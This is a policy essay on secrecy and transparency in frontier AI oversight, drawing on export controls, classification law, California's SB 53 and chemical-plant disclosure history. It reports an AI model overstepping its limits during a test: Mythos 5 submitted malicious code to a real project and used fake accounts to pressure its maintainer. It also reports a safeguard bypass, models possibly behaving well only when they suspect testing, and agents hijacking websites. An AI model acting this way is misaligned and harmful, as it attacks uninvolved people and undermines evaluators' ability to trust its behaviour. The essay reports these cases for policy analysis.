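Britain already gets some findings to the public this way. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute found, but none that CAISI found. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, since the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But the British findings show that testers can examine a model privately and still tell the public something useful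 when the model is released.

The case for secret rules is the weakest. Attackers gain little from knowing which official makes a decision or how a company can apply to become a partner. Secrecy makes it easier for officials to change the rules as models improve, but they could also publish the changes. If the framework includes the threshold or describes the secure environment in detail, the government could redact those passages. It seems to have no need to withhold passages that only repeat the 30-day limit, which is already public in the president's executive order.

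## Legal routes to classifying frontier AI work

The federal government can keep its own test results secret, but private companies hold most of the knowledge about how frontier models work. Officials cannot classify that knowledge just because it is dangerous. They can restrict it in other ways, such as export controls. In June 2026, they issued an export control order that led Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models.

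### Why dangerous research is not automatically secret

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the main rules on classification, applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. It doesn't cover a result that a developer pays for and keeps to itself, such as the seven-out-of-ten hacking score in the earlier example.

The order does not define "control", so an agency might argue that it controls a model that a developer has lent it for testing. That would be plausible for the agency's copy and notes, but not for the developer's original. If regulating a company were enough to control its information, officials could classify almost anything a bank or drug manufacturer knew, and Congress would have had little need for separate secrecy laws for inventions and nuclear data.

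Even when information belongs to the government, officials may not classify it to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. However, they can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and harmful (the mosaic effect). A federal file comparing every developer's security measures could become classified even if each developer had published its own.

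### Contracts and clearances

A contract is the simplest way to bring private work under these rules. If the Navy pays a developer to build a model that tracks submarines, the developer produces the results for the government, and officials can classify them. A contractor that creates something it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

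Employees need a clearance to read classified information and must promise not to reveal it, even after they return to their ordinary work. Suppose the National Security Agency tests the model in the example, discovers a second way past its safeguard, classifies the finding and tells one cleared engineer at the company. The engineer can't explain the problem to the uncleared colleagues who maintain the safeguard, and the company can't describe it in its transparency report. If those colleagues later find the same weakness independently, their result is unclassified, but the company might struggle to prove that nobody gave them a hint.

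Companies can refuse such contracts, so this route works only for developers that want the government's money or information.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can silence an inventor who has never worked for the government. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out the process for private inventions:

1. The patent office shows defense agencies any application whose publication might harm national security.
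2. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and it withholds the patent.
3. The order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the office renews it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires.
4. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may later be able to claim compensation.

The Federation of American Scientists counts 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The patent office imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 45 in 2020. Private inventors received only 76 orders over those five years, and none in 2024. Nestor (2026) argues in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that orders against private inventors may violate the First Amendment, and that inventors have great difficulty getting a court to hear that argument. Nestor also cites a 1980 House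 report that found the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

The Invention Secrecy Act would miss most secret AI work because it takes effect only when someone files a patent application. An applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, so a developer that wants to hide a training method has good reason not to apply. Patent law also lets inventors publish first and file within a grace period, so a foreign intelligence service may have read the paper before an agency sees the application.

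### Export controls and the June 2026 order

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology without classifying it. They have long covered software and unpublished technical data, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

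The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on one company through a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. It could not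 check its users' nationalities in that time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries. The law firm found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person regardless of country.

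The main legal question was whether using a model remotely counts as receiving an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

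Commerce could reply that a foreign company can distill a model from its answers, so access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules treat ordinary software differently. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet showing a foreign national the finished program is not a deemed export. The government's argument is stronger for the weights. But Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

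The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the workaround made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can examine only Anthropic's technical case.

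Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter that let approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards.

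The department lifted all the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses and advance copies of its threat reports. Executive Order 14409 had made such cooperation voluntary ten days before the export order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the June letter had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one.

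No court decided whether the order was lawful, so the Commerce Department can try the same approach again, and the next developer will know little more about its limits than Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress had asked for the factual basis of the order, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had skipped a public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies.

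The order restricted access to the models but did not stop Anthropic from talking about them, and the company published its objections the same day. If the government had been able to classify the dispute, the public might have learned only that two models were no longer available.

### The Atomic Energy Act and the Progressive case

Congress could go further and make some AI knowledge secret by law. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the category of Restricted Data for information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. Such information is called "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official deciding to classify it, even if a private citizen works it out. Obama's executive order on classification leaves these rules separate from the ordinary system.

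The government tested how far the rule reaches in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the activist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had assembled it from public sources, but the Department of Energy argued that it still contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court to block publication.

American courts very rarely stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to do so in the Pentagon Papers case, which concerned a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against the magazine on March 9, 1979, and replaced it with a preliminary injunction later that month. He found that publication would cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which met a test two justices had proposed in 1971.

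Warren also compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes his view that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, while one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning can justify almost any restriction if the feared catastrophe is large enough, however unlikely the publication is to cause it. A court would need to ask how much the article added to what a hostile government could find out anyway.

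According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, newspapers soon published the same kind of information, the government abandoned the case, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979. The newspaper reports showed that other people could find the information. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether born-secret rules can bind a journalist who uses public sources.

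A similar AI law would face the same problem on a larger scale. Few people have a peaceful reason to design a hydrogen bomb, but thousands of companies and universities train AI models with overlapping methods. Suppose Congress restricted every important method for training models above 10^26 operations. A graduate student who discovered one while training a small model might break the law by publishing it, even if DeepSeek had already described something similar in a technical report. A court would probably struggle to find irreparable harm in the student's publication.

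Such a law could also undo much of SB 53. Developers might need federal permission before publishing a safety framework or test summary, in case either contained restricted AI data. A narrower statute covering only weights and a few unpublished methods would avoid many of these problems, but legislators would have to update the list as methods spread.

### For and against building advanced AI in secret

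In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) proposes regulating AI models according to how dangerous they are. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety evaluations, while the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. For the most dangerous models, a new classification system would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need clearances and would work in government-audited data centers.

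Arnold has written books about the harms of excessive secrecy and generally supports disclosure, but thinks disclosure can't stop espionage. The article cites a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to start automating AI research within a few years, which would make weights and algorithms extremely valuable to China. He thought private companies could not protect them and predicted that the government would take over much of the work.

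Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI, argues the opposite in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at essentially all intellectual work. Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would raise the risk of losing control of it, because few experts could spot mistakes. He says it would also give too much power to whoever ran the project.

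Aschenbrenner's best argument on safety research is that a country with a secure lead can slow down and fix problems. But the lead doesn't help if nobody notices the problems. Another company's researchers found the technique that set off the June dispute, and Anthropic then tested its fix with government help. A secret project could hire skilled testers, but it would lose the help of people it had not thought to invite.

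A project that became secret would also lose many of its foreign staff. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says foreign nationals make up over half of the researchers at top AI companies. The government normally gives clearances only to citizens, so Arnold's rules could exclude even permanent residents, whom the June order did not affect. The institute considers foreign employees a serious espionage risk. Some may be, but excluding all of them would remove many loyal researchers and let rival countries recruit them, and it would not remove spies who are American citizens.

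The effect on speed depends on how much theft the secrecy prevents. Suppose a successful theft would shorten American developers' lead by six months, and strict secrecy would cut the chance of one from 60 to 20 percent. Secrecy would then preserve an expected 2.4 months of the lead (0.4 × 6). If clearances, lost staff and separate buildings delayed the work by four months, the country would end up with a smaller lead than it would have had without strict secrecy. These numbers are invented, but Arnold concedes that secure data centers take years to build, while models improve within months. Protecting the weights first would probably achieve more per month of delay than classifying the whole project.

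Concentration of power is the strongest objection to full secrecy. Aschenbrenner would rather trust elected government and a military chain of command than a company's chief executive. That preference is reasonable only if legislators and judges know enough to intervene, which depends on the quality of oversight of secret government programs. The June episode is not encouraging, because one cabinet secretary withdrew a product worldwide by private letter, then chose who could have it back and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

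Much of the disagreement is about two different kinds of secret. Arnold's evidence about theft supports hiding weights and the details of how to build a model, but not the model's existence or rough capabilities, which Kokotajlo thinks outsiders most need to know about.

### Models that only their makers know about

A company can already keep a model's existence secret without government help. Developers use new models internally while they add safeguards and reduce running costs before releasing them. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones, and thinks the gap is probably growing. Companies use them to write code and speed up AI research, so the models can affect what a company builds next before anyone outside knows they exist.

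Federal rules mostly don't cover this period. The early access in Executive Order 14409 is for models that a developer plans to release, and nobody has to ask the government about a model still under development. Lutnick's June letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and was not subject to any export controls. Foreign employees might therefore have been free to use a stronger model than the ones the government had restricted.

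California's confidential summaries of internal risks fill part of the gap, but developers normally send them only every three months. A company could finish a model just after one summary, use it for two months and release it before the next was due. If the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Anthropic has said of most Claude models it released in 2026, the law might not cover it. The federal government knows little about a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

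The institute offers three remedies. The government could extend its voluntary testing to undisclosed models, require access to them, or have companies report regularly on what their best internal models can do. The first two would apply to any model that matches or beats the company's own best score on the classified hacking benchmark, so a company could not avoid review by saying it never planned to release the model. However, a company that trains models constantly might have to submit new versions every few weeks, and the benchmark would miss a model that was dangerous in some other way.

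Regular reports would be less intrusive. The institute suggests that they include benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to internal use, and weaknesses in the models and the systems around them. The reports would go to the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI, among others, and the collected weaknesses would be as attractive to a spy as the files in California. The public would be no better informed than before. Like the institute, Kokotajlo objects to companies keeping their best models to themselves, but he wants the public to know about them as well as officials.

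## What is lost when the public cannot read the reports

Public reports let people outside a company check whether it keeps its promises. This takes three steps:

1. The developer publishes a promise, such as a safety framework.
2. An outsider compares the promise with what the developer did.
3. An authority investigates, or customers go elsewhere.

If only the government can read the reports, the second step fails. Officials can still make the comparison, but nobody else can check whether they did, or press them to act on what they found. Part of the third step fails too, because customers can't react to a broken promise they never hear about.

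Enforcement of California's SB 53 relies heavily on outsiders because no official has to check that developers follow their frameworks. ARI, an advocacy group that helped lead the September campaign to get the White House framework published, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers

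In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the evidence, which came from documents anyone could read.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to comply with the law, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier would determine the safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gives a tier for any of the dangers.

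OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer one explains how its existing practices fit specific legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for hacking, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "critical". It is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model behaves as intended but assigns no tier for loss of control, so readers can't tell which safeguards the company's own rules require. The complaint may be weakest for manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention.

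The public can't tell from published documents whether OpenAI assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, or never assigned them. If it did assign them, the dispute would be about whether its transparency reports were complete. If it didn't, it probably broke its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. An official with access to OpenAI's records could quickly find out which happened.

California's Attorney General seems to have published no finding on the complaint, and the Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws. The third step has therefore not visibly happened. But the Midas Project could not have made the complaint if OpenAI had sent its framework and system cards only to the state.

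A public complaint can be useful even without a penalty. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require for models with high hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the wording was "ambiguous" but rejected this interpretation, pointing to a narrower one in the model's safety report. Customers who had relied on the broader interpretation now knew that OpenAI did not share it.

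### A British test that went wrong

Governments can publish serious findings about a company's model too. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack simulated networks. It had left internet access on and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

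The institute discovered the problem on July 28 and published its first account a week later, after warning GitHub, the platform that hosted the project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that staff had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that they had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules.

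A fuller inquiry followed on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model had attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. They replayed the incident without internet access:

1. They took the summary that the model used to keep track of its earlier work.
2. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no role in the test, or that the model was on the real internet.
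3. They let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually wrote that the attack would cause harm and was outside the task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25. So the mistaken belief can't fully explain the behavior.

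Publication let others examine this reasoning. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they considered invalid and explained why. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants. The researchers rejected this inference because human programmers use such assistants too, and any reader can judge whether they were right.

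Readers can also compare the inquiry with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which came out the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but differed on why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have realized they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better training. The difference matters to a company that wants to use a newer model, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may not behave well in ordinary work.

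The institute did not publish the full transcripts. A small number of its researchers and Anthropic's could read them without redactions, and a larger group could read redacted versions. The published excerpts hide the names of the people involved and the test network's code name. Withholding this material protects the people Mythos 5 targeted and may let the institute reuse the test, but readers can't check whether the excerpts are typical. METR should be able to check, because it is receiving the transcripts for an independent review. The institute also lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model, so its suggestion that training had rewarded convenient conclusions remains a hypothesis.

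Despite these omissions, the institute published its main findings about an American model, while its American counterpart, CAISI, had been under instructions since June to pause its public reports.

### What employees can report

An employee may know what public documents leave out, such as whether OpenAI ever assigned the missing tiers. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees if they win.

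Employees outside safety roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that break no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong for the safety staff who qualify, but it fairly warns other employees not to assume the AI law protects them.

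SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes evidence to a journalist or to the Midas Project. Whistleblowers can help an authority investigate, but the law gives them little help in informing outsiders who check whether companies keep their promises.

They have even fewer options once information is classified. Suppose the cleared engineer in the earlier example, who learned from the NSA of a classified method of bypassing a model's safeguard, believes the company is about to release the model without fixing the flaw. If the company had found the flaw itself, the engineer could normally report it to California's Attorney General. But giving the classified finding to state officials who aren't authorized to receive it could be a federal crime, and a state employment law can't prevent the prosecution.

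The engineer could still go to a federal inspector general who is cleared to hear the complaint or, through set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. The engineer could also challenge the classification if it seemed meant to hide a violation of law. But the people who hear the complaint or the challenge must also keep the secret, so the company's customers would learn about the flaw only if one of those people persuaded the government to release the information.

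### Decades of suspicion about a few numbers

The NSA's earlier work on cryptography shows how secrecy can make innocent conduct look suspicious. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to create and check digital signatures. The NSA had supplied a "seed" number for each curve, which a public formula scrambled to produce part of the curve's definition. Anyone could check that calculation, but the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from.

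Some cryptographers worried that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found curves that it secretly knew how to break. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that they had reason to worry, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. A more innocent story, also popular, was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke about deserving a raise. Solinas reportedly forgot the wording, and he died in 2023.

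In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) confirmed this with a separate program and dated the seeds to 1997–98.

This origin left far fewer ways to rig the curves. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so there were only about 63 million possible starting points. If a secret weakness affected one curve in a billion, the chance that at least one of those starting points produced a weak curve first would be only about 6 percent. The method produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA supplied, which is still unexplained. However, a rule that rejected only half of the seeds could not by itself have picked out a very rare weakness.

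The secrecy did limited harm, because most researchers already trusted the curves, according to Anthropic. But it also seems to have had no benefit, since the curves were public and knowing that the seeds came from a clock would not have helped anyone break them. The NSA could have prevented much of the suspicion with a short explanation in 2000.

The same agency now helps set a secret threshold for reviewing AI models, and companies may suspect favoritism even if its decisions are purely technical. It should at least record its reasons while the decision-makers still remember them.

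### Who reads the reports

A published safety framework can inform the public through a few competent readers, if they tell everyone else what they find. Critics can reasonably doubt that publishing one is enough by itself, because few people will ever read it.

The reports do have such readers. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard that tracks changes to the major developers' safety policies and violations of them. Journalists and independent experts also read incident reports quickly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the British institute's first account on the day it appeared, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the technical version a day later. Two days after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach,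 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) compared it with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had included almost none of the models' own reasoning, which METR had quoted. Someone who read only OpenAI's report might not have known this was missing.

Legislators also use public evidence. On September 9, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about new evidence that the company's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their activity. He also raised reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that Astra was harder to audit than earlier models. The same day, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to explain the limits of its safety tests more fully. The timing doesn't prove that the letter or any other criticism caused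 the revision, but readers can at least see in the public change log that OpenAI made it.

These examples are skewed toward famous companies and dramatic incidents. A smaller developer could weaken its framework without anyone noticing, and no one seems to have a good measure of how many people read these documents.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers publish. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new questions and a different group of companies. Disclosure was mostly voluntary, and the 2025 scores varied widely, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI. IBM's models are not among the most capable, so it may have had fewer valuable secrets to protect. The 2025 scores came out shortly before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has helped.

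## Chemical hazard information before and after September 2001

AI disclosure laws are too new to have much of a record, but the United States has debated a similar problem for chemical plants for more than 25 years. People who live near a plant want to know what an accident there could do to them, and a terrorist could use the same information to choose a target.

### Worst-case estimates for the neighbors

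In 1984 a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with several laws on chemical accidents, including section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act. It requires plants that hold large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and makes the plans public. About 15,000 plants had filed one by April 2000, according to *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), a rule that the EPA and the Department of Justice proposed on access to the plans.

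A plan estimates how far a hypothetical release would spread. For the worst case, the plant assumes a release of the largest amount it keeps in any single tank or pipe. It can count on safety features that work without people or power, such as a wall around the tank, but not on sprinklers. It then reports how far away the release could cause serious short-term harm, how many people live within that distance, and whether there are schools or hospitals there.

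For example, if a toxic cloud would stay dangerous for three miles, the affected area is a circle of about 28 square miles. At 1,000 residents per square mile, the plan would report about 28,000 people, although the wind would carry a real cloud over only part of the circle.

EPA left plants considerable freedom in how they prevented accidents, partly because it expected them to do more if the public could see their plans.

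### The 1999 compromise

Many of EPA's outside advisers wanted the plans on the internet. The FBI and intelligence officials objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the most damaging target. EPA agreed to post the plans without the worst-case sections, but a FOIA request could still have forced it to release those sections electronically.

Congress closed this gap in August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*. The act exempted the estimates from FOIA for one year. During that year the president had to assess how much posting them would increase the risk of terrorism and how much publicity would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The president then had to issue rules on access, and the exemption would end if the rules were late. Most plants also had to hold a public meeting about their plans.

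The act restricted officials and approved researchers, but not residents or the plants. An official who willfully released the estimates could be fined up to $1 million for a year's violations, but could not be imprisoned. The restriction covered the documents, EPA's database and any state or national ranking of plants. Officials could still share the underlying facts. For example, a fire chief could tell a town meeting that a cloud might travel three miles, but could not hand out the page containing that figure.

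This distinction makes some sense, because a terrorist can't easily compare remarks at thousands of town meetings. However, EPA found that many local officials were so worried about the penalties that they refused to obtain or discuss the estimates.

### Weighing terrorism against accidents

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that posting the estimates would make an attack more likely. No terrorist had yet caused a release from an American plant, but police had stopped two plots in the previous two years. The department judged each kind of information separately, and the final rule largely followed its judgments:

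| Information in the estimates | Risk if posted online | Allowed online from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, population, schools and hospitals in range, maps | Greatest | No |
| Chemical, quantity, speed and cause of the release | Appreciable | Mostly no |
| Safety systems | Least | Yes |

Posting information about the safety systems added little intelligence value, because other parts of the plans already contained nearly the same information.

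EPA assessed the benefits of publicity. In five years, plants had reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people and injured 8,300. As evidence that publicity could help, EPA cited the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of industrial pollution. Reported emissions had fallen 43 percent since 1988, while industrial production rose 28 percent. Other factors contributed, but plants that journalists had called the worst polluters cut their emissions faster than others. This is fairly good evidence that bad press affects pollution, but weaker evidence about rare disasters, because journalists have less to report until one happens.

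Neither assessment estimated how many lives publication would save or how many deaths it would cause. The Department of Justice and EPA explained in their final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), that they lacked the data. One critic objected that accidents had happened, while the government could not name any successful terrorist attack on an American plant. The agencies replied that a deliberate release could be far worse than an accident, and that publication would create the danger immediately while its safety benefits would take time.

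The dispute was hard to settle because an increase in the risk of terrorism too small for any agency to measure could have outweighed the benefit of publication. The accidents killed about 6.6 people a year. If publication prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 0.66 lives a year. It would cancel out this benefit if it also raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed 1,000 people by 0.066 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,500. This is a rough calculation that ignores injuries, and the tenth and the 1,000 are invented.

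### Reading rooms

The agencies settled on reading rooms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) requires at least 50 across the country, and the rules were still in force in August 2026. Visitors who show government photo identification and sign in can read the estimates for up to ten plants anywhere in the country each month. Visitors who prove where they live or work can also read the estimates for every plant that could affect that area. Visitors may take notes but may not copy or remove the documents.

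At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read 15,000 plans. The limit therefore lets residents read about the plants near them but makes it impractical for one person to gather the whole collection, which would help a terrorist compare targets.

EPA also had to provide an online tool that shows whether an address might be within reach of a release. Critics told EHS Today in 2000 that the plan would be useless to most people living near plants, because they would not find the name of the chemical or the site online. This was somewhat overstated, since the executive summaries were online and some contained the full estimates. But reading rooms are inconvenient. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* says that some rooms require several days' notice and that some states have none. EPA had warned in its own benefit assessment that people rarely request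 documents on paper.

### What went offline after September 11

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, EPA removed from its website even the parts of the risk plans that it had considered safe to post. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took down its whole website for a time, and the government asked libraries to destroy a CD-ROM about public water supplies.

Congress also created new categories of unclassified information that agencies can withhold. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 covers "critical infrastructure information", such as a description of a power grid's weak points, that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. This information is exempt from FOIA and state public records laws, and an official who knowingly leaks it faces up to a year in prison. A 2006 law protected the vulnerability assessments and security plans that high-risk chemical plants had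 to prepare for the department.

### RAND's study of 629 datasets

Agencies removed information quickly after the attacks and with little guidance. The government's mapping agency then asked the research organization RAND whether public maps and similar data really helped attackers. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, summarize the study, which proposed three tests:

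1. Would the information help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
2. Could an attacker easily get it elsewhere, including by looking at the site?
3. What would the public gain and lose if the government restricted it?

The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and selected 629 datasets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive details. They rated the datasets on how useful they were and how available the information was elsewhere. They left officials to judge the public's gains and losses because nobody had good methods for measuring them.

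| Result | Datasets | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed relevant to an attacker at first glance | 493 | 78% |
| Potentially useful after closer study | 36 | 6% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

RAND's mapping experts produced the estimate of 493 on their own, and its specialists in how attackers choose targets produced the lower estimate of 36. An AI developer deciding what to redact under SB 53 is in much the same position as the mapping experts, because it may know little about what an adversary needs.

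For example, much information about an oil platform off California was available outside the federal government. A federal website gave the platform's location and a picture of it, and so did the local county. A diving magazine described conditions in the surrounding water, and an episode of *The X-Files* showed several parts of the interior.

RAND also identified 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn since the attacks. Only four were both potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere. The researchers accepted that withdrawing the other 35 may have been prudent at first, but recommended that agencies reconsider.

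The study did not examine the mosaic effect, meaning what an attacker could learn by combining datasets. It also excluded information that agencies were already withholding from FOIA requesters on security grounds. Its results therefore don't show that the worst-case estimates would have been safe to post.

### A neighbor's request for the Navy's maps

Glen Milner lived near Indian Island in Washington State, where the Navy stores explosives. In 2003 and 2004 he requested information under FOIA, including data and maps on the safe distances around the explosives. The Navy released most of the documents but withheld the maps and data because it thought releasing them would endanger the base and the people around it (JURIST, *Supreme Court rules against government in Freedom of Information case*, 2011).

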